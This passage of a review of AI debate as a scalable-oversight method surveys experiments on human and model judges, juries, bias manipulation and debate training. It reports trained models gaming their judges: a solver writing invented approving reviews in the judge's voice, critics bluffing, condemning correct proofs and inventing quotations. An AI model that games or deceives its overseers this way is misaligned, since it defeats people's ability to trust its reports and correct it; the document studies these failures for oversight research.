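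Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief would carry over to another question. Some participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but the improvement could have been chance. Their score was almost the same as in the main experiment, though the sample was small enough that the true difference could have been more than ten points in either direction.

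Judges' confidence was a more useful signal. People who judged alone or before discussing the debate were correct in 61.3% of their verdicts. When they gave their confidence as at least 85 out of 100, they were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. A developer could therefore use only the confident verdicts and send the other debates to better judges. This might stop working in training, because debaters would be rewarded for making judges confident whether or not the judges were right.

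### How far can rhetoric move a verdict?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested manipulation directly. In debates about four detective stories with known culprits, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Neither could invent evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon, including logical fallacies, or anchoring the reader to information from earlier in the debate.

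They produced 68 debates, four of them without manipulation. They tested each manipulated debate on six language models and showed it to people only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Because of this filter, the experiment tests rehearsed rhetoric better than it tests ordinary bad style. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus by naming the culprit.

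Manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Participants chose the first speaker's side 67% of the time when that side was manipulative and about 50% of the time when its opponent was. The shift is half the difference between these two rates. Because the manipulation could help either side, it did not lower accuracy overall. In training, however, the shift would reward a debater for manipulating the judge, whether or not the debater's side was right.

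The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 points for longer arguments. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study was too small to show whether some techniques worked better than others.

Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged when they added a manipulation, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain that the jargon was empty. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that nobody exposes, whereas debate is meant to give the opponent a reason to expose them. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable, but not how much of this vulnerability would remain if the opponent could respond.

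The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulative side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and someone who has just voted against a side may be more willing to call it biased.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues present this as an order effect. However, each story was debated in only one order, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories. The culprits in the first pair may have been easier to identify. Running each debate in both orders would show whether the order mattered.

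Participants who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. But the people who focused on physical evidence may have been better at solving mysteries anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest having the judge use a checklist, as researchers have proposed for trial judges, to consider evidence, logic and replies separately before deciding. Nobody knows yet whether this would help in AI debate.

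### What if the judge is a model?

Developers will probably use models to judge most debates in training. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, looks closely at 24 debates that a Gemini 1.5 Pro judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error of its own, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument.

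The comparison with an interactive proof assumes that the judge can recognise an error once the honest debater has found it. Here, the honest debater found the error, but the judge didn't recognise it. The other 12 debates, all on common misconceptions, went wrong for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

Model judges can also err mostly in one direction. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues compared 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers. Rerunning the same judge would not help much, because a proposer with a wrong answer can benefit from that tendency every time.

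Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to several models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance, and three other proprietary models changed by at most about three points. The small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers also told some models to hold the true or the false general belief about a topic. Debate moved copies of Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief they started with. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for copies with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for copies with the false one. Debate helped some misinformed judges. For example, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it was still usually wrong.

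These assigned beliefs may be a poor substitute for real ones. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, and a model could interpret these instructions as contradictory. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The models probably already had the relevant information, so they had less to gain from debate than people did.

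Rahman and colleagues found a more favourable result for models on COVID-19 claims. Model judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for models without personas. Whether a model can replace a human judge may therefore depend on the topic and on how developers set up the model. A judge's accuracy with untrained debaters also does not show how well it will hold up in training. Kenton and colleagues found that weaker judges were less robust in training, although an extra rebuttal partly made up for this.

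### Are several judges better than one?

A recursive debate splits a claim into smaller ones until the judge can decide them. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors in these decisions could let a dishonest debater win. The paper proposes juries as a defence. If jurors have different biases, an argument that exploits one juror may fail on the others. But if they share a bias, voting preserves the error, and adding more jurors with that bias does not help.

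Voudouris and colleagues also argued that a jury should be tested on the worst claims a debater could deliberately steer the debate to, rather than on its average accuracy. They left open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether a jury should mix people with AI models.

Carro and colleagues tested all four, though with debaters who defended assigned statements and did not look for the jury's weak spots. These are their results for people:

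| Who decides | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Individuals who then talk to each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Individuals who then talk to two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains for the single judge and the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. The votes reused verdicts from the other experiments, so they are not independent evidence that debate works. Voting itself also helped only modestly. If three judges are each right 61.3% of the time and err independently, their majority should be right 67% of the time. Majority votes were actually right 62.5% of the time, but the sample was too small to show whether shared errors caused the difference.

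Discussing each debate for three to ten minutes hardly changed people's accuracy. Groups that mixed people with AI models seemed to gain some accuracy from discussion, but the gain could have been due to chance.

The results for the model panels are harder to interpret because most judges were told to hold the true belief in half of the panels and the false one in the other half. If judges simply followed their instructions, the majority verdict would be right about half the time. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 53.8% of the time by majority vote and 55.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Neither was significantly better than their verdicts before the debate. Panels of seven were not significantly better than panels of three.

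Forcing the copies to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% because they conformed to the majority. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. Without that requirement, judges in the minority still switched more often than those in the majority, and minority judges who were right switched more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%).

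Discussion worked better in panels that combined different models. Diverse panels of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the diverse panels, judges in the minority were more likely to give in when they were wrong than when they were right. This supports the argument for diverse juries, but the diverse panels also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Carro and colleagues did not test simple voting in diverse panels, which would have tested the argument most directly.

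Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models that judged whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three 89.61%. Three judges as accurate as the best one would have reached about 97% if their errors had been independent, but the top judges shared most of their mistakes. When models discussed their verdicts, no group beat its strongest member.

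A developer who wants a jury should measure how often its members make the same mistake before adding more jurors. To approximate the worst case, she could train a debater against some of the jurors and see whether the lies that fool them also fool the rest.

### Could an honest debater rule out bad questions?

A panel tries to improve the judge's answers. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) instead proposes changing the debate so that a correct argument can succeed despite some wrong answers. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones.

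Suppose ε is 1%. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may choose up to 1% of all possible questions to the judge. If the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with his own. Alice can then win only if her argument holds up no matter which questions he chooses. An honest Bob will choose questions that people tend to get wrong, so Alice can no longer win by exploiting those mistakes.

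Bob can't list so many questions in advance, so the protocol uses a saved copy of him, as in cross-examination. Whenever a question comes up, the debaters ask the copy whether to reject the judge's answer. The developers test the copy on a random sample to make sure it doesn't reject too many answers.

The protocol's drawback is that a dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true claim. If Alice's argument depends on one human judgement, he can reject that judgement and win. So Alice needs several lines of argument that do not all depend on the same few answers. Prover-estimator debate has a similar limitation, because it gives little credit to fragile arguments.

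A more basic difficulty is that the judge's 1% error rate depends on which questions she is asked. Suppose she is wrong about 100 of the 10,000 questions that people might ordinarily face. If trained debaters end every debate at one of those 100, she will be wrong in every debate, even though she is right about 99% of ordinary questions. Developers can see which questions the debaters reach, but they often don't know the right answers.

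One reader asked how anyone could measure ε without an answer key. A reply suggested having teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions. Another option was to raise ε until debate stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. The reader also pointed out that any one topic covers only a tiny share of all questions, so if Bob chooses his 1% after seeing the topic, he may be able to reject every question relevant to it. The basic result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and UK AISI was unsure how much of it would hold for realistic debaters.

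### Do these failures favour the trial comparison?

The proof comparison gives reason to expect trouble from a fallible judge, especially one whose systematic errors skilled debaters could exploit. The digit experiment fits this well. But we could not predict from the 2018 theorem that people will prefer longer arguments or resist evidence against what they believe.

The trial comparison fills in some of these details. If a debate is like a trial, rhetoric and prior beliefs should affect verdicts, and both did. This supports the comparison only modestly, because psychologists have found the same biases in many settings outside court. Liu and colleagues chose their manipulations from research on biases in people and algorithms, and could have chosen them without thinking about juries.

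The trial comparison makes more distinctive predictions about when a mistaken judge will recover. In the coin game, a jury with the wrong initial opinion can recover if it weighs new evidence properly, but not if it counts evidence for one side twice. The sceptics in the COVID-19 study moved towards the truth, like the jury that weighs evidence properly, while the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with false beliefs moved away from it, like the jury that double-counts. But neither experiment measured how judges weighed each piece of evidence, so other explanations are possible.

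The trial comparison also fits the logic puzzle results better. The Gemini judge often failed to benefit when a debater identified a logical error, much as mock jurors often failed to benefit when an opposing expert criticised flawed science. A defender of the proof comparison could reply that the judge was too weak to check the last step and that a stronger model would have managed it. This is reasonable for puzzles with simple steps, but the same problem could return whenever debaters argue about something beyond the judge's understanding.

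So far, trials have been a less useful source of remedies. Jurors usually deliberate before they reach a verdict, but in these experiments deliberation did not help people and made panels of identical models perform worse. Independent voting, which the Condorcet theorem supports, worked better. Real jurors have much longer to deliberate, so these results may not apply to them.

Most of this evidence shows that the comparison to an interactive proof rests on a false assumption, which its proponents already knew. Whether the comparison to a trial adds a real prediction depends on what happens when an opponent can answer a manipulative argument. Liu and colleagues' experiment could test this if the other side were allowed to rewrite its rebuttal. If the 8.6-point shift then disappeared, people's biases would matter mainly when nobody challenged them. If it persisted even after the opponent explained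 the trick, debate would have the weakness that the trial comparison predicts.

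## What do debaters learn when they are trained to win?

Untrained debaters argue much as they would anywhere else, so a judge sees only the misleading arguments that happen to come up. Training is a harder test for the judge, because the model makes thousands of attempts and whatever wins becomes more frequent.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit flaws in that source unless something, such as an opponent, prevents it. They also found that tricks are easier to learn than mathematics. When they trained models on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to win over the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They think this is because a judge may make the same mistake on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

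### An early success

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small Llama model to argue for assigned answers about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages the debaters quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Models trained as lone advisers also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

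Debaters and advisers learned different habits in training. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The advisers quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. A second judge, not used in training, largely agreed with the training judge about which debaters were most convincing (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed much less about the advisers (0.51). The advisers had probably learned the training judge's quirks.

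Refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two advisers who never saw each other's arguments. Debates with one round worked as well as debates with two. These results fit the economists' models of trials, in which opposing parties help mainly by bringing out evidence, better than the comparison with interactive proofs, in which they help by narrowing a dispute. But the judge could not read the story, so it needed evidence most.

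### Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment

In the experiment Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, the judge sees the whole problem, so a critic can help only by reasoning about it. Alice, the solver, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. Bob, the critic, writes a critique of it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six verdicts favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

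One model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob, and can reason privately before it writes. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which can solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The debater model started training slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge reads Alice's solution without a critique. In the other, an answer key replaces the judge, which shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect supervision.

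| Who sets the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| The judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| An answer key | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, but this gain was only two percentage points. The comparison used four runs with a critic, three without, and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

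Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key sees only the rising reward, so can't tell when to stop training. With a critic, stopping late did much less harm.

Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments approving her own solution in the voice of the judge or an imaginary Bob. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

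In one problem, a boss places nine numbered letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and mentions at lunch that letter 8 is done. In how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice counted the sets of letters from 1 to 7 that could still be in the pile, and answered 128. This assumes that letter 9 is always waiting on top of the pile after lunch, but the secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. Each set of *k* letters left from the first seven therefore allows *k* + 2 orders, for a total of 704. After her wrong answer, Alice wrote a series of invented reviews in which Bob found no flaws and the judge found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted her answer.

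When Alice trained with Bob, she didn't develop this habit, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side made the hacking faster, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why debate worked better.

### What did the critic learn?

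Kenton and colleagues wanted Bob to act like a "highly motivated defense attorney", who argues the case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Bob attacks Alice's answer, but he resembles a defence lawyer because he only has to create doubt, while Alice has to convince the judge that her answer is right. Lawyers may not knowingly make false statements to a court, but Kenton and colleagues don't mind if Bob lies, because the developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest.

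Bob learned to point out steps Alice had skipped and claims she had not justified. He also learned to use bold type and capital letters, to insist that the flaws in her solutions were catastrophic and irrefutable, and to quibble about the wording of the problem. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but this had no lasting effect because he was not rewarded for confirming them.

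Only the word limit kept this behaviour tolerable. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long critiques, much as people were in the detective-story experiment. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training leads by default to judge hacking, or winning through features unrelated to correctness, unless developers restrict the players. A word limit is a crude restriction, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

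Kenton and colleagues tested whether Bob could have done better by being honest. They used the answer key to train him on solutions from a fixed Alice. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. So he could often tell whether a solution was right but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy to learn from.

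This weakens the comparison to an interactive proof, in which a debater who knows the truth can always lead the verifier to a step that settles the dispute. The rules of this game may be partly responsible, because the judge rules on Alice's final answer, not on the disputed step, and flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. Even after Bob exposes a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

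### When the judge rejects correct answers

A smaller team reported a similar experiment in July 2026, with less reassuring results. The team trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with a much weaker Llama model as the judge. The proposals became more accurate, and their accuracy on new problems ended up between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained with an answer key. But in the longer version of the game, the judge increasingly rejected correct proposals after about 50 training steps.

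The critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, general terms, for example by saying that it did not meet the standard of a complete proof. When each side had a second turn, the critic first agreed that the proposal seemed correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same behaviour also developed, though more slowly, when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

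The published results come from one random seed, and the team spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of the easier problems in this set, which they think led the team to limit its reasoning artificially. The model that Kenton and colleagues used had more left to learn. Still, both experiments produced the same kind of critic, and the answers improved in both anyway.

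### How can answers improve while verdicts get worse?

Reinforcement learning typically compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. It doesn't matter whether the judge accepts many attempts or few, as long as correct ones get higher rewards than wrong ones.

Suppose 90% of a model's solutions are correct, and consider three judges:

| | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Verdicts that are right | Advantage of a correct solution |
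|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 87% | 50 points |
| After a critic has learned to be harsh | 25% | 5% | 32% | 20 points |
| After a solver has learned to flatter | 98% | 94% | 89% | 4 points |

The harsh judge is wrong about two-thirds of the time, yet it gives a correct solution five times the advantage that the flattered judge does. The flattered judge is the worst at training debaters, even though its verdicts are the most accurate. This is why Kenton and colleagues measured their judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The three judges here would score 0.42, 0.14 and 0.08.

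Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate training, likewise argues that a judge's verdicts need only be informative on average. In an experiment that supports this, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and told Bob to try to get wrong verdicts. The judge did worse than with an ordinary Bob, but Alice's accuracy improved by about as much. But if the critic wins every debate, every attempt earns the same reward and the solver learns nothing about mathematics.

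We wouldn't expect this result from comparing debate to a trial or an interactive proof. A trial exists to produce a verdict, and a court that decided two-thirds of its cases wrongly would be a scandal. Complexity theorists define completeness and soundness by what the verifier accepts, and the harsh judge is close to sound but far from complete. In training, however, developers use the verdict as a reward and then discard it. The nearest legal parallel is the effect of litigation on people who never go to court, such as a surgeon who keeps careful records because a hostile lawyer may read them.

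This is reassuring only if nobody relies on the verdicts. In the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a company accepts a paper from its AI agent only if the paper survives several debates, and a critic who can defeat any paper would make that check useless. The critic's habits may also matter because Alice and Bob are the same model, so the system that developers deploy has practised bluffing. Kenton and colleagues measured the model's accuracy at mathematics and left effects on deception to later work.

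### Why does it help to speak last?

Alice has to write a solution that withstands any objection Bob might choose, while Bob chooses his objection after reading her solution. In an interactive proof, this order doesn't hurt a correct argument, because the verifier never accepts a false objection. With a fallible judge, it gives Bob an advantage even though he and Alice are equally capable.

Suppose Bob could make 20 false objections to any correct solution, and each has an independent 10% chance of fooling the judge. If he has to pick one before he reads the solution, he wins 10% of the time. If he can read it first and predict the judge's reaction, he has an 88% chance of finding one that works. Now suppose Alice can reply, and her reply defeats four out of five objections that would otherwise have worked. Bob's chance falls to 33% if he can predict which objections she will fail to answer,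 and lower if he can't.

A rebuttal gives Alice the last word, which she may also misuse. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Given a rebuttal, Alice responded with capital letters and accusations of her own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and Alice became almost as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. With the stronger judge, rebuttals made no difference, since its verdicts were already reliable.

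The team behind the July experiment suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Arnesen and colleagues had already used simultaneous speeches, which prevent either side from gaining an advantage by seeing the other's final statement, but also prevent either side from answering it. The team also suggested penalising the critic whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is empty. This requires a judge who can recognise empty criticisms, and the judge in that experiment became less able to do so.

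Mock-jury studies gave no way to predict which side the order of speeches would favour. Training makes the effect of order more predictable, because a debater that always speaks last has thousands of chances to learn how to use that position.

### Does the critic need to be trained?

Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study these effects. It generated many outputs and selected those the judge rated highest, a method called *best-of-N*, instead of training a model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 50,000 outputs and cost about $500 per problem. The judges were weaker open models. This method lets researchers optimise the proposer and the critic separately.

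Deeper debates resisted judge hacking in some settings but not in all. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. After the researchers added a critic, the same selection raised accuracy, and a rebuttal raised it further. Both additions also helped on visual puzzles. These gains were larger than those from letting the proposer think for longer. On formal proofs, however, rebuttals made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy, and extra thinking helped more than debate.

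Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference overall. An ordinary critic told to attack worked about as well as an optimised one. If this result holds up, the adversarial training central to the 2018 proposal may be unnecessary.

In contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics that did not train alongside Alice did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse. The two results may be compatible. Best-of-N can only select from outputs a model already tends to write, and it treats each problem separately, so it cannot discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. A solver that is actually trained can discover such tricks, and a fixed critic may not keep up. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main experiments, too few to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

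When stronger critiques helped, they usually contained a worked counterexample. One proposed program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a branching network. A weak critique contained checks of several small cases, none of which showed a mismatch, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the case of a walker who starts in the middle of three points in a row. The formula gives 6 for this case, while the critique put the correct answer at 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The formula is wrong, but the correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The judge was right to reject the program, but it relied on a wrong calculation that it hadn't checked.

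### How good does the judge have to be?

Debate seems to need a judge that checks the debaters' claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training any of them. Elasky and colleagues scored each judge out of 100 on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. They also examined a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself.

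| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain over a lone adviser | Judge checked for itself in debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 7 to 14 points | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 16 points | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | None detectable | 31% |
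| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | None detectable | 53% |

The judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic problem in eight, but benefited a great deal. Debate helped in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. The two judges that did not benefit checked less once a critic was present, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. There were only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it is impossible to say which matters more.

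A reader of a post by Elasky and colleagues objected that a critic free to agree is a "scaffolded grader" rather than an opponent. The reader also distrusted the scoring, which can reward a judge just for becoming less lenient. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 50 when it accepts half of them, but only about 40 when it accepts 90%. Greater strictness probably doesn't explain the result, because a judge that had only become stricter would also have rejected more correct answers, and these judges did not.

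Both conditions may change once training begins. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied how quickly a judge comes to accept wrong answers when a model trains against it without a critic. The experiments used two small Qwen models, school-level mathematics problems and eight judges, most of them larger than the model in training. In the worst case, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%.

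Wang wanted to know whether hacking depends on how far the judge is ahead of the model or on the quality of the judge itself. A 3-billion-parameter judge had about six times as many parameters as the model it supervised, while a 7-billion-parameter judge had about five times as many as a larger model. The first judge lost half of its initial ability to reject wrong answers after about 26 steps of training, compared with about 90 for the second. If the relative gap were what mattered, the first judge should have lasted at least as long. A second planned comparison gave the same result. Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were fooled less in the end, but there were too few cases for Wang to formally separate the two explanations. Size was also an unreliable guide, because judges of similar size from different developers gave very different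 results.

The mistakes could be very simple. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A critic could have pointed out the error, but Wang's experiment cannot show how much that would have helped.

Most tasks for which developers want to use debate have no answer key, so they need another way to notice that a judge is failing. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that takes no part in training. But in experiments from March 2026, models trained against judges that reason at length scored well with a stronger judge too, partly by learning misleading outputs that also fooled other judges. A good score from a second judge may therefore mean only that the two judges share a weakness.

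## What happens when debaters are unequal, assigned a side or not truly opposed?

In most debate training, one model plays both sides, so the debaters are about equally capable. In many experiments the rules also assign each copy an answer to defend, and each copy gains only by beating the other. Developers could change any of these arrangements, and a capable enough model might undermine the competition between its copies. How much each arrangement matters depends on whether debate is compared to a trial or to an interactive proof.

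### Does a better lawyer change the verdict?

A lawyer's effect on a case is usually hard to measure because lawyers and clients choose each other. Philadelphia provides an unusually clean test because, from April 1993, the city assigned every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to its public defenders and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the outcomes for about 3,100 of these defendants in cases from 1994 to 2005.

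Many defendants changed lawyers. At a later hearing, only 59% of those assigned to a public defender had one, as did 15.5% of those assigned to a private lawyer. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by the type of lawyer the city first assigned them, then scaled up the difference. For example, 26.2% of defendants assigned to private lawyers received a life sentence, compared with 19.5% of those assigned to public defenders. Dividing this 6.7-point gap by the 44-point difference in the share of each group that had a public defender gives an estimated reduction of about 15 points in the chance of a life sentence. The table shows their preferred estimates, which also adjust for differences between defendants and cases.

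| Outcome | Average for defendants assigned to private lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 4 points lower, which could be chance |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter |

In relative terms, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The result for life sentences is the most robust. Without the adjustments, the estimated reduction in murder convictions falls to 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

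Eloquence probably explains little of this. The public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses, while the private lawyers were paid too little to make thorough preparation worth their time. This resembles the coin game with unequal costs, in which one side can present more evidence. Public defenders' clients were also 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, so some of the benefit may have come from negotiating with prosecutors rather than persuading a jury. The study shows that outcomes depend on the lawyer, but it can't show whether better lawyers made them more accurate, because nobody knows which defendants had committed murder.

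The trial comparison still predicts that a stronger debater will win some cases it should lose. The proof comparison suggests that the honest debater only needs to be able to do its own part, however strong its opponent is. In the prime-counting game, Bob can beat even a brilliant Alice who overstates the total if he knows the true counts, but he can lose to a mediocre one if he doesn't. Some newer protocols protect an honest debater with limited computing power even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Developers would then not need to match the debaters' abilities, though this conclusion assumes that the judge never errs.

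### Do model judges favour the stronger advocate?

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran a study similar to the Philadelphia one with language models. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, and had four models write arguments for both sides. A judge model then read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different models, and chose the winner. They repeated this 24,000 times with randomly chosen advocates, so an advocate that won more than half its cases must have won because of its arguments, not because it had better cases.

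The 20 judges tested included some that were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A judge can also seem hard to sway because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, was the judge least affected by the quality of the advocates. But it changed its verdict 58% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides, and 82% of the time when it read only an argument for the side it had rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its larger reasoning budget, changed only 11% of its verdicts when the order was reversed and 7% when it read only the opposing argument, which looks more like independent judgement. A developer choosing a debate judge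 would need all three measurements.

The judges responded partly to legal substance. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the real lawyers' arguments and matched it against a copy without one, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But the judges also seem to have responded to something that people did not. They ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates disagreed on 80 of the 180 pairs, so human opinion is an unreliable standard here too.

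These trials show that advocacy can move a model's verdict, but not that it moves the verdict away from the truth. The cases had divided experienced judges, so there was no agreed answer, and a good judge should be open to the better argument. The advocates also had no chance to reply to each other. Suttle adds in *Judge Dread?* (2026) that we don't know whether human judges are less persuadable, because finding out would mean experimenting on them.

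If the same thing happens on questions that do have an answer, average accuracy may not show it. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, and a stronger debater gains 15 points whichever side it takes. If the stronger debater defends the correct answer in half the debates, the judge will be right in 90% of those and 60% of the others, which is still 75% overall. But when the stronger debater defends a false answer, it wins 40% of the time instead of 25%.

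### Why can more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The researchers ranked 20 debaters in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself and measured how often the judge was right. Extra skill helped both copies, but helped the one with the correct answer more. Because these debates were between equals, the result does not refute the trial comparison. When the judge heard from only one adviser, a more skilled adviser made the judge less accurate.

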